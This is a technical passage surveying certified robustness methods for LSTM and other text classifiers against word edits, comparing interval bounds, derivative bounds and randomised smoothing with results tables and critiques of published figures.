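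In the example, after "to the", the box for one deletion contains the state after "to" alone and the state after "the" alone. At "movie", ARC runs the cell on that box twice, once with "movie" and once with the box around "film" and "movies". At the end, ARC merges the boxes for all the allowed counts and checks that the classifier gives the correct class throughout the merged box.

The saving, which is small for three words, is large for a full sentence. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, of which six can be deleted and ten others have eight synonyms each. Allowing up to two deletions and up to two substitutions gives 65,142 variants, whereas ARC needs at most 15 interval steps per word, or 300 in all. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. However, merging ranges loosens the bounds. For example, merging a range from 1 to 2 with a range from 10 to 12 gives a range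 from 1 to 12, most of which no variant can reach.

Xu, Shi and colleagues had used a similar recursion for substitutions alone in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Their framework automatically computes linear relaxations for networks of any structure. Back-substitution gives a linear bound with a separate term for each word, and the recursion then finds the worst set of substitutions within a limit on their number.

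### What ARC certifies

Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs with 100 hidden units on SST2, a two-class dataset of film-review sentences. They used ARC's bounds in a mixed loss like the one above. The allowed edits were deleting a stop word (such as "the" or "of"), duplicating a word, and replacing a word with a synonym. With at most two edits of each kind, they could also run the classifier on every variant to compute the exact robust accuracy.

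The table compares ARC with standard training and with adversarial training against HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose harmful edits.

| Edits, up to two of each kind | Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and substitutions | Standard | 84.6% | 4.6% | 68.9% |
| | HotFlip | 84.0% | 4.3% | 74.6% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
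| Duplications and substitutions | Standard | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| | HotFlip | 82.5% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| | ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Deletions and duplications | Standard | 84.6% | 1.2% | 65.2% |
| | HotFlip | 84.4% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 69.4% | 74.6% |

Compared with HotFlip training, ARC raises certified accuracy by 55 to 69 points but true robust accuracy by only 2 to 6 points. Certified training here mainly makes robustness easier to prove. The standard LSTM already withstood every allowed deletion and substitution on 68.9% of sentences, but interval bounds could prove this for only 4.6% of sentences.

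Bidirectional LSTMs did about as well, with certified accuracies of 70.9%, 59.8% and 66.2% for the same three sets of edits. Accuracy under an attack can overstate robustness, so it is a poor substitute for a proof. For duplications and substitutions, HotFlip training gave 76.6% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but the true robust accuracy was 55.5%, slightly below that of standard training.

Zhang and colleagues also extended ARC to Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along the branches of a sentence's grammatical structure. On a five-class version of the data, ARC certified 17.1% to 30.9% of sentences, while 37.6% to 41.9% were actually robust. In two of the three cases, ARC failed to certify about half of the robust sentences.

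ARC certified 74.2% of the SST2 sentences for an LSTM against a set of edits designed for film reviews, more than for any of the three sets in the table. The edits can change "this movie" to "the film", drop "one of" from phrases such as "one of the most", repeat a question or exclamation mark, and replace up to two words with synonyms. Reviewers could plausibly make these changes, whereas duplicating arbitrary words produces sentences such as "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material".

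More edits loosen the bounds. Zhang and colleagues took the LSTM trained for two duplications and two substitutions, and varied the number of each:

| Edits of each kind | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 61.9% | 68.9% |
| 4 | 45.0% | too many variants to check | 67.9% |
| 5 | 41.7% | too many variants to check | 67.6% |

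The gap between the certified and the true figure grows from 3.6 points with one edit of each kind to 12.4 points with three. With five edits of each kind, a sentence can have up to about $10^{10}$ variants, but certifying the whole test set still took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### Loose bounds or a weaker model?

On film reviews, the trained LSTM is less robust than the convolutional network, and loose bounds explain little of the difference. The LSTM is provably robust on 63.0% of the reviews and the convolutional network on 74.2%. Jia and colleagues suggest that interval bounds may be loose for recurrent networks because looseness grows along their long chains of computation. But the attack lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 64.7%, so perfect bounds could add at most 1.7 points to its 63.0%.

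Loose bounds could still have made it so through their effect on training. An LSTM whose bounds widen at every word has to lose more of its sensitivity to the text before the worst-case loss falls. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this by comparing bidirectional LSTMs on the same collection of reviews, IMDB. The certified and true figures below are for up to two substitutions.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | True robust accuracy |
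|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, any number of substitutions (Jia and colleagues' method) | 76.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Intervals, up to two substitutions (ARC) | 86.3% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial, within convex hulls (ASCC) | 82.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |

The architecture can evidently do better than 76.8% on reviews. ASCC searches the convex hulls for harmful points without using interval bounds, and its LSTM is the most robust of the three against two substitutions, although interval bounds certify none of its reviews. The LSTM trained with interval bounds against every substitution at once is the least robust against two, even though two should be easier to withstand. Training for interval proofs over such large regions therefore seems to damage the model itself.

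A second comparison shows that the better choice of bounds depends on how the LSTM was trained. On 100 SST2 sentences with up to three substitutions, POPQORN certified 28% for a standard LSTM and ARC certified 5%. For an LSTM trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC certified 67%. POPQORN had the harder task because it needs norm balls, which Zhang and colleagues made wide enough to reach the farthest synonym. It also crashed on 45% of the sentences for the ARC-trained LSTM. Even so, POPQORN's linear relaxation was clearly tighter on the standard LSTM, and interval training removed the need for it. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

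Some of the LSTM's deficit may be due to tuning. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a published certified accuracy of 67.83% for the interval method with a convolutional network on IMDB. Wang, Yang and colleagues reran the method on the same architecture with a new schedule and a larger vocabulary, and reached 76.00%. The difference is about 8 points, compared with 11 between Jia and colleagues' two networks, and nobody in these studies retuned the LSTM with the same effort.

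### Methods tested only on convolutional networks

Three related methods have results for convolutional networks but not for LSTMs. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limit the number of substitutions without a recursion. They represent the whole sentence as one long vector $x$ and list every version $p$ that differs from it by a single substitution. For up to $\delta$ substitutions, their region is the convex hull of $x$ and the points

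$$
x + \delta\,(p - x) .
$$

The region contains a sentence with $\delta$ substitutions because that sentence is the average of $\delta$ points, each of which moves one word's vector toward its synonym by $\delta$ times the distance between them. The region also contains those points themselves. When $\delta$ is 2 or more, no text corresponds to such a point unless another word's vector lies there.

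This overshoot probably explains part of the gap in certified accuracy on SST2. For up to three substitutions, Zhang and colleagues quote 44.5% for the convolutional network of Huang's group and 73.3% for an LSTM trained with ARC, although the two networks' true robust accuracies were almost equal, at 76.5% and 77.9%. An LSTM therefore doesn't always do worse than a convolutional network, at least on short sentences and when its bounds count the edits more precisely.

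Huang and colleagues also covered typing errors, letting up to three characters change to a neighbouring key. One sentence can then have 1.4 million variants. A network with adversarial training withstood the HotFlip attack on 74.9% of the sentences, but an exhaustive check showed that it withstood every variant on only 25.8%. The network trained with intervals scored 73.1% on both. One error that the attack missed and the exhaustive check found was "you've sern them a million times", which changed the prediction from negative to positive. Huang and colleagues list recurrent networks as future work.

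Wang and colleagues train the word embeddings to have small substitution boxes. Their loss pulls each word towards its synonyms in every coordinate and pushes it away from randomly chosen other words until they are a set distance apart. Without this push, chains of neighbours would draw "good" and "terrible" together. Combined with interval training, these embeddings raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 76.73% to 84.78%. With one pass of ordinary training instead of interval training, certified accuracy was 72.37%.

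Part of the gain comes from Wang's group keeping words without substitutes, which Jia and colleagues had deleted. With those words deleted, the improvement was from 76.16% to 82.40%. Smaller boxes should also help an LSTM, since the embedding comes before the first cell. But the proof linking box size to robustness covers only linear layers and increasing activation functions, so it would need an extra step for gate products.

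The third method certifies edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute a number $G$ such that one edit can change the score gap by at most $G$. The certified radius is the gap divided by $G$, rounded down. If the gap is 1.7 and $G$ is 0.8, one or two edits cannot change the prediction. They get $G$ by computing a similar constant for each layer and multiplying these constants together, using a distance that also works between sequences of vectors of different lengths. They train the network to keep $G$ small.

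Computing a certificate takes a single run of the network. On AG News, the method certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Huang's group reported a true robust accuracy of 87.1% for two typing errors on the same dataset, but each of those errors could only replace a character with one neighbouring key. Here the attacker can use any character and change the length of the text.

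Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that intervals cannot handle edit distance, because they need inputs of fixed length and because a box that allows any character at any position contains every text of that length. ARC's recursion avoids both problems in principle. It keeps separate boxes for different numbers of edits, so only a few positions could use the box around the whole alphabet. An LSTM that reads characters could get a certificate for edit distance from three short programs, for deletion, insertion and replacement. The bounds might be too loose to prove much, since every merged box would have to contain the states that follow any character. Zhang and colleagues tested ARC only on words.

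## Bounding the derivatives of the LSTM

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' certificate divides the score gap by the largest change one edit can cause in it. The same idea works for word embeddings. If the score gap changes by at most 2 per unit of movement in an embedding, and a substitution moves the embedding by 0.3, the gap changes by at most 0.6. This method requires only a limit on the network's derivatives, not bounding planes.

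### A limit for every input and output

The simplest limit is a Lipschitz constant, a single number that caps the change in output per unit of change in input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a whole matrix instead. For a function with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $F_i$, a growth bound matrix $M$ satisfies

$$
\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a region } \mathbf{X}.
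$$

If $\mathbf{X}$ contains the straight line from the original input $x$ to the changed input $x + \delta$, the mean value theorem gives

$$
|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| .
$$

For a word substitution, $|\delta_j|$ is at most the largest difference in coordinate $j$ between the original word and any allowed substitute.

The matrix distinguishes sensitive coordinates from insensitive ones. For $F = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, a substitution that changes $x_2$ by 1 and leaves $x_1$ fixed changes the output by 0.1. The matrix gives a bound of exactly 0.1, while a single constant would give a bound of at least 3.

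Bouri and Saoud also wrongly state that the largest entry of $M$ is a Lipschitz constant when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. For $F = x_1 + x_2$, both entries of $M$ are 1, but increasing both inputs by 1 increases the output by 2. The correct constant is the largest row sum of $M$. The inequality above does not depend on this claim.

### The entries for one LSTM step

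One LSTM step takes the embedding $x_t$ and the previous states $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$, and returns $h_t$. Consider a single unit. Let $a^f, a^i, a^c, a^o$ be the inputs to its forget gate, input gate, candidate and output gate, and let $w^f_j, w^i_j, w^c_j, w^o_j$ be their weights on coordinate $j$ of the embedding. Differentiating $h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$ gives

$$
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_j} = w^o_j\,\sigma'(a^o)\tanh(c_t) + o_t \tanh'(c_t)\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_j},
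$$

$$
\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_j} = w^f_j\,\sigma'(a^f)\,c_{t-1} + w^i_j\,\sigma'(a^i)\,\tilde c_t + w^c_j\, i_t \tanh'(a^c).
$$

The terms in the second line are the word's effects on how much of the old cell state is kept, how much new material is added, and the new material itself. The derivatives with respect to $h_{t-1}$ have the same form, with the recurrent weights in place of the input weights. The derivative with respect to the unit's own old cell state is $o_t f_t \tanh'(c_t)$.

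Each matrix entry is an upper bound on the absolute value of one derivative over $\mathbf{X}$. Bouri and Saoud compute it with interval arithmetic, bounding each factor and then combining the ranges. Both $\sigma'$ and $\tanh'$ peak at zero, with values of 0.25 and 1 respectively, and decrease on either side, so their maximum on any range is easy to find.

The method therefore still uses intervals and ignores how the factors depend on each other. Suppose all four weights are 0.1 and every slope and gate takes its largest possible value. If the old cell state lies between −1 and 1, the entry is 0.175. If it can reach 20, the entry is 0.65. In the actual cell, when $c_t$ is near 20, $\tanh'(c_t)$ is almost zero, so the hidden state barely changes. Bounding the factors separately does not capture this whenever the range of $c_t$ also includes zero.

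### From one step to a sentence

A changed word alters both $h_t$ and $c_t$, and both feed the next step, so chaining needs limits on the derivatives of $c_t$ as well. Let $s_t$ contain both states, let $A$ limit the derivatives of $s_t$ with respect to $s_{t-1}$, and let $B$ limit those with respect to $x_t$. With absolute values taken entry by entry,

$$
|\Delta s_t| \le A\,|\Delta s_{t-1}| + B\,|\delta_t| , \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\Delta s_T| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{T-t} B\,|\delta_t| .
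$$

Weighting the hidden-state part of the bound by the absolute values of the final layer's weights gives an upper bound on the change in the score gap. The certificate holds if this upper bound is smaller than the original gap.

Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix only for the last cell in each direction of a bidirectional LSTM. This doesn't certify robustness even to a change in the last word, because the backward LSTM processes that word first and its effect passes through all the remaining cells.

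Chaining would also bring back the wrapping effect and its growth from word to word, because $A$ contains only absolute values. This is close to what happens with interval bounds. Xie and Alanwar show that, as the perturbation shrinks, the loss in an interval bound approaches the sum, over all paths through the network, of the product of the absolute derivatives along each path.

Small enough weights prevent this growth. *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) gives strict conditions under which the effect of any change to an LSTM's state decays geometrically. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, the absolute values of the recurrent weights in each row must sum to less than 0.1 for the input and output gates, at most 0.025 for the candidate, and less than 0.01 for the forget gate.

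LSTMs trained under these conditions matched ordinary ones at modelling music and nearly matched them at labelling the words of flight queries (an F1 score of 94.6 against 95.1). They were clearly worse at predicting the next word, with a perplexity of 113.2 against 95.7, where lower is better. Sentiment classification may be closer to the easier tasks, but Miller and Hardt did not test it.

### Adding the curvature

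A slope limit has to cover the steepest point in the region, even if the network is nearly flat around the actual sentence. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits on how quickly the slopes change. Their Smooth Growth Bound Tensor $\mathcal{T}$ bounds every entry of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives:

$$
\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le \mathcal{T}_{ijk} .
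$$

Their inequality has a linear and a quadratic term:

$$
|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j||\delta_k| .
$$

This is true but never useful as a certificate. The linear term alone is already a valid limit, and adding a quantity that cannot be negative only loosens it. The paper's proof begins with something better, the gradient at the original input, and then replaces it with the larger $M$. Without that replacement, the bound is

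$$
|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right||\delta_j| + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j||\delta_k| .
$$

Certificates for feed-forward image classifiers already use the local gradient in this way. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a closed formula for the radius. Let $m$ be the score gap, $g$ the size of its gradient at the input, $L$ a limit on the gradient everywhere and $K$ a limit on the curvature. The slope limit certifies a radius of $m/L$, and the curvature version certifies

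$$
\varepsilon = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Km}}{K} .
$$

The curvature version limits the change more tightly for perturbations below $2(L-g)/K$, so it helps when the network is much flatter at the input than at its steepest point and its slope changes slowly. It never helps when the input is at the steepest point.

For the LSTM, the tensor comes from differentiating the gate formulas twice. Some of the paper's formulas omit terms that link the word to the previous state. For example, the forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so the second derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $x_j$ and $c_{t-1}$ is $w^f_j\,\sigma'(a^f)$, but the paper gives zero. The paper's inequality still holds because its linear term is sufficient on its own. The tighter version with the local gradient would be unsound if the tensor were too small.

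### Both bounds on one small classifier

The earlier classifier, whose score gap is $\sigma(v) - 0.2v - 0.4$, has a gap of 0.131 at the original input $v = 1$. The slope of the gap, $\sigma'(v) - 0.2$, always lies between −0.2 and 0.05, so $L = 0.2$ and the slope limit certifies a radius of 0.131/0.2, or about 0.66.

At $v = 1$ the slope is −0.0034, and the sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.0962 in absolute value, so the bound that uses the local gradient certifies every $\varepsilon$ for which $0.0034\varepsilon + 0.0481\varepsilon^2$ stays below 0.131. The published second-order bound uses 0.2 instead of 0.0034.

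| Method | Certified radius around v = 1 |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.32 |
| Slope limit plus curvature, as published | 0.58 |
| Slope limit over all inputs | 0.66 |
| Slope limit over the perturbation region only | 1.19 |
| Gradient at the input plus curvature | 1.62 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.68 |
| True radius | 1.68 |

The slope limit gives a larger radius than interval bounds here because it adds the slopes of $\sigma(v)$ and $-0.2v$ before taking the absolute value. Bounding the two slopes separately gives a limit of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 and a radius of only 0.29, which is smaller than the radius from interval bounds.

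Linear relaxation does best because its lines follow the curve's direction. A slope limit on the sigmoid allows any path through the original point that is no steeper than 0.25 up or down. Over the range from 0 to 2, the region containing these paths is 0.5 wide at its ends, compared with 0.38 for the interval bound and less than 0.05 for the relaxation's two lines. Using curvature together with the signed local slope reduces the width at the ends to about 0.1.

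Planes should keep their advantage over many steps, because back-substitution preserves the signs that chained derivative limits discard at every word. Curvature limits grow even faster than slope limits, since the chain rule of Entesari and colleagues involves the square of the earlier steps' slope limit. If each step has a slope limit of 1.2 and a curvature limit of 0.5, the limits after 23 steps are 66 and about 9,000.

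Training can keep the curvature down. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, penalised a curvature bound while training feed-forward networks on handwritten digits. With this penalty, their certificate clearly beat the one from CROWN, a linear relaxation method. They warn that without it, curvature bounds can be large enough to make the certificate useless. Their certified accuracy fell from 69.79% with two layers to 53.19% with four, although it stayed above the roughly 45% of interval training. This drop with depth may matter for LSTMs, since a 23-word review passes through an LSTM cell 23 times. None of these studies compares derivative bounds with planes on an LSTM.

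### From bound to penalty

Bouri and Saoud use the matrix to train the network. With $L_{\text{ce}}$ the ordinary classification loss, they minimise

$$
(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{ce}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} ,
$$

and Bouri and colleagues minimise

$$
L_{\text{ce}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk} .
$$

The LSTMs have 64 hidden units and 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings, so one cell's matrix has 64 × 428 = 27,392 entries and its tensor has about 11.7 million. The matrix penalty still takes little compute because it covers only the last cell. With it, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for interval training. The penalty reduced the sum of the matrix's entries from 96.50 to 45.33.

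A smaller sum does not by itself mean a larger certified radius. The penalty doesn't account for the score gap or the final layer, so training could halve every slope in the cell and double the final layer's weights, leaving the network exactly as sensitive as before. The worst-case loss in interval training measures the score gap directly. Abad Rocamora's group avoid the problem in another way. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), they divide each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the constant of the whole network to at most 1.

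### Accuracy under attack, reported as certified accuracy

The "certified robust accuracy" in both LSTM papers is measured only by running attacks. Neither paper reports the share of test texts for which the derivative bound proves the prediction safe. The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call certified is their bidirectional LSTM's accuracy on IMDB reviews under one attack, PSO. Singla and Feizi, by contrast, compute certified accuracy from the curvature bound itself.

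The evaluations use IMDB and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions and answers on ten topics, and attack 1,000 test texts from each. The PWWS attack replaces influential words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. GA is the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, and PSO searches over combinations of substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

The table shows accuracy in percent for bidirectional LSTMs. SEM gives synonyms the same code, ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training, and FTML moves the vectors of synonyms closer together. The FTML row comes from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022), and both later papers omit it.

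| Training | IMDB, clean | PWWS | GA | PSO | Yahoo!, clean | PWWS | GA | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Intervals | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 54.3 | 47.3 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| SEM | 86.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 57.0 | 56.1 | 55.4 |
| ATFL | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 62.3 | 61.9 |
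| FTML | 87.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 71.4 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| Matrix and tensor, as published | 88.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 66.4 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.8 |
| Matrix and tensor, as a share of all texts | 88.4 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 59.6 |

In this empirical test, the matrix penalty barely lowers clean accuracy and beats every other defence except FTML, which is ahead under PWWS and GA. Its large lead under PSO on IMDB is harder to trust. For the other defences, accuracy under PSO is within two points of accuracy under GA, but with the matrix penalty it is 6.5 points higher. The figures for the other defences match the 2022 paper to the decimal, so Bouri and Saoud probably copied them, and their own PSO attack may have used different settings.

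The published tensor results on Yahoo! Answers are more than 20 points above clean accuracy, so they can't be shares of all texts. The paper's definition of accuracy under attack counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas the copied rows count all texts. Multiplying the published figures by clean accuracy, as in the last row, makes them comparable. The tensor then no longer has an advantage over the matrix alone under any of the three attacks on either dataset.

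The headline gain of "up to 23.4%" in certified accuracy has the same flaw. It comes from a convolutional network, not an LSTM, on Yahoo! Answers under PSO, with published figures of 90.7% for the tensor and 67.3% for the matrix. The network's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so 90.7% of the correctly classified texts is about 57% of all texts. Measured over all texts, the gain becomes a loss of about 10 points. The corresponding published gain of 21.2 points for the LSTM becomes a loss of 9.

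### State-space models

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks whose state follows a linear rule. In S4, one of the first to succeed on long sequences,

$$
h_t = \tilde A h_{t-1} + \tilde B x_t , \qquad y_t = \tilde C h_t + \tilde D x_t .
$$

The derivatives of this step are constants, so Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix directly from the weights, without estimating any ranges. Its entries are the absolute values of $\tilde C \tilde B + \tilde D$ and $\tilde C \tilde A$. The second derivatives are zero, so a curvature penalty has no effect.

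S4 was still much less robust than the LSTM. On IMDB, S4 trained with the matrix penalty kept 49.4% accuracy under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO, while the LSTM kept 76.8% and 84.3%. A standard S4 model had a clean accuracy of 88.1%. These figures are also empirical. One possible reason for the lower robustness is that the penalty covers only a single step. A word read $k$ steps earlier affects the output through $\tilde C \tilde A^k \tilde B$, which can stay large for hundreds of words in a model built for long memory.

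Xie and Alanwar use interval bounds to compute certificates for state-space models. Mamba and minGRU avoid wrapping, so the width of the interval stays bounded however long the text is. They use this bound to derive certificates that hold when any number of copies of a perturbed passage come before a document.

Small minGRU-type models trained on one task with this certificate as part of the loss kept clean accuracy above 80% in every run. The certificates for any number of copies of the document covered almost as many documents as those for the document alone. Mamba models trained the same way fell below 78% clean accuracy in two of three runs.

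## Certificates from random sampling

Randomised smoothing avoids having to follow a change through every gate and every word, which bounding derivatives or gate products requires. It makes many randomly altered copies of a sentence, runs the classifier on each and returns the class with the most votes. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the sentence cannot change the winning class. The argument uses only the classifier's outputs, so it applies equally to an LSTM, a transformer or a commercial model whose weights are secret.

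The network that classifies each copy is the base classifier $f$, and the majority vote is the smoothed classifier $g$. With $\tilde X$ a random copy of the sentence $X$,

$$
g(X) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(\tilde X) = c\big).
$$

### The guarantee for masked copies

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which keeps a few randomly chosen words in each copy of the sentence and replaces the rest with a blank symbol. Suppose the sentence has $h$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and an attacker replaces $d$ words with anything.

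In some copies, the blanks hide every word the attacker replaced. Such a copy is identical whether it comes from the original sentence or the altered one, so its vote stays the same. The attacker can influence only the other copies, whose share is

$$
\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.
$$

At worst, the attack changes the votes of all these copies from right to wrong. If $p$ is the share of right votes before the attack, the share afterwards is at least $p - \Delta_d$. The certificate for $d$ words holds if $p - \Delta_d$ is above one half.

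A 40-word news item has 91,390 possible copies that each keep four words, so we classify a random sample of 5,000. The classifier assigns 4,250 of them (85%) to the right class. The share among all possible copies could be slightly lower. The Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for proportions, puts it at 84.1% or more with 95% confidence.

| Words replaced | Copies the attacker can influence | Right votes guaranteed |
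|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 48.6% |

The certified radius is therefore three words. Even with a unanimous vote, it could not exceed six, because at least one of seven replaced words would appear in 55% of the copies.

Hiding more words makes the guarantee stronger but the votes less accurate. With the transformer RoBERTa as the base classifier, RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 85.8% with 95% hidden. On SST2, accuracy with 90% hidden was 49.6%, no better than guessing. A short review often has only one or two words that carry its sentiment, and these are hidden in most copies.

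Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of five words on AG News and two on SST2. Both figures are probably one too high, because their published procedure increases the number of replaced words until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed. This would explain why they report a median radius of one word on AG News with 40% of the words hidden. At that rate, a single replaced word appears in 60% of the copies, which is enough to overturn any vote, so the radius should be zero.

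They also multiply $\Delta_d$ by a factor $\beta$, the share of correct votes among the copies that contain a replaced word. This is valid if $\beta$ is known for the words the attacker picks. They approximate $\beta$ by $p$, which is nearly equal to it when the replaced positions are random, but an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. In the example, the approximation certifies four words, although an attacker could pick four words whose copies had all voted correctly and cut the true share of correct votes from 85% to 49.5%. Setting $\beta$ to 1, as in the table, makes the proof valid again.

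### Random synonyms

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace every word of a copy with a random draw from a set of similar words. An attacker who swaps "good" for "fine" changes the set from which the copies draw. If the two sets share 98% of their members, the draws can agree 98% of the time. With $q_t$ the smallest overlap for any allowed substitute at position $t$, the vote share of any class can change by at most

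$$
Q = 1 - \prod_t q_t .
$$

With two classes, the correct class needs a vote share above $0.5 + Q$ for the prediction to be certified. For ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 98%, this threshold is 68.3%. It rises to 90.1% when the overlaps are 95%, and at 90% it exceeds 100%, so certification is impossible.

A film review can have a hundred replaceable words, so these overlaps have to be almost perfect. SAFER achieves this for many words by following chains of synonyms. If a chain links no more than 100 words, they all share one set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote, just as if the words had been merged into one vector. For longer chains, each word's set consists of its 100 nearest neighbours.

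The limit of 100 words per set is a compromise. On IMDB reviews with a convolutional network, a limit of 20 gave 88.5% accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. A limit of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and a limit of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

These certificates hold even if the attacker replaces every word at once. On the same task, Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% certified accuracy for the interval training of Jia's group, so smoothing certified only about 18 more of the 1,250 reviews. Smoothing gained more from being usable with a stronger model, and certified accuracy reached 87.4% with BERT, another transformer. Ye and colleagues did not test an LSTM.

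### Noise on embeddings and positions

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports results for LSTMs. It uses a different kind of noise for each kind of edit. For substitution, it replaces words with random synonyms, favouring close ones, and for reordering, it shuffles word positions. For insertion, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, and for deletion, it blanks out random words; in both cases it also shuffles the text.

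Their LSTM was bidirectional, with 150 hidden units and 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They certified 500 texts from each dataset, classifying 100,000 copies of each text for a confidence of 99.9%. These are the reported certified accuracies at the lowest noise level:

| Texts | Average length | Standard LSTM, accuracy | SAFER, substitution | Text-CRS, substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
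|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 words | 91.8% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 88.6% | 91.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 81 words | 89.8% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| IMDB reviews | 215 words | 86.2% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 82.2% | 86.0% |

The Text-CRS figures appear to count every correctly classified text with a radius above zero. With two classes and a vote of 51% to 49%, the substitution formula gives a radius of 0.2, but swapping one word for its closest synonym requires a radius of 1. Such a text counts as certified even though the certificate covers no edits. On IMDB, all four figures are within three points of the noise-trained LSTMs' ordinary accuracy, as we would expect if almost any majority counts. In the paper's plots, certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero.

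The SAFER column may therefore measure a stricter form of robustness. If Zhang, Hong and colleagues ran SAFER as published, its 77.8% on IMDB measures robustness to every combination of listed synonyms. That would make it the closest statistical counterpart to the 63.0% certified for an LSTM with interval training, although the synonym lists differ.

The proof for substitution also has a gap. It treats a word's synonyms as points on a line, so that swapping "good" for "excellent" only shifts the noise along the list for "good". In practice, the smoothed classifier receives only "excellent" and samples from that word's own list, which may differ from the list for "good". SAFER's overlaps account for this difference.

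Gaussian noise gives a certificate closest to the norm balls of earlier sections. If $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share, $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the certified Euclidean radius is

$$
R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),
$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.38 at the lowest noise level, and all the words share that allowance. Zhang, Hong and colleagues estimate that a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of insertions drawn from a word's three nearest neighbours. More noise allows a larger radius, but at three times the noise the insertion figure for IMDB fell from 82.2% to 71.4%.

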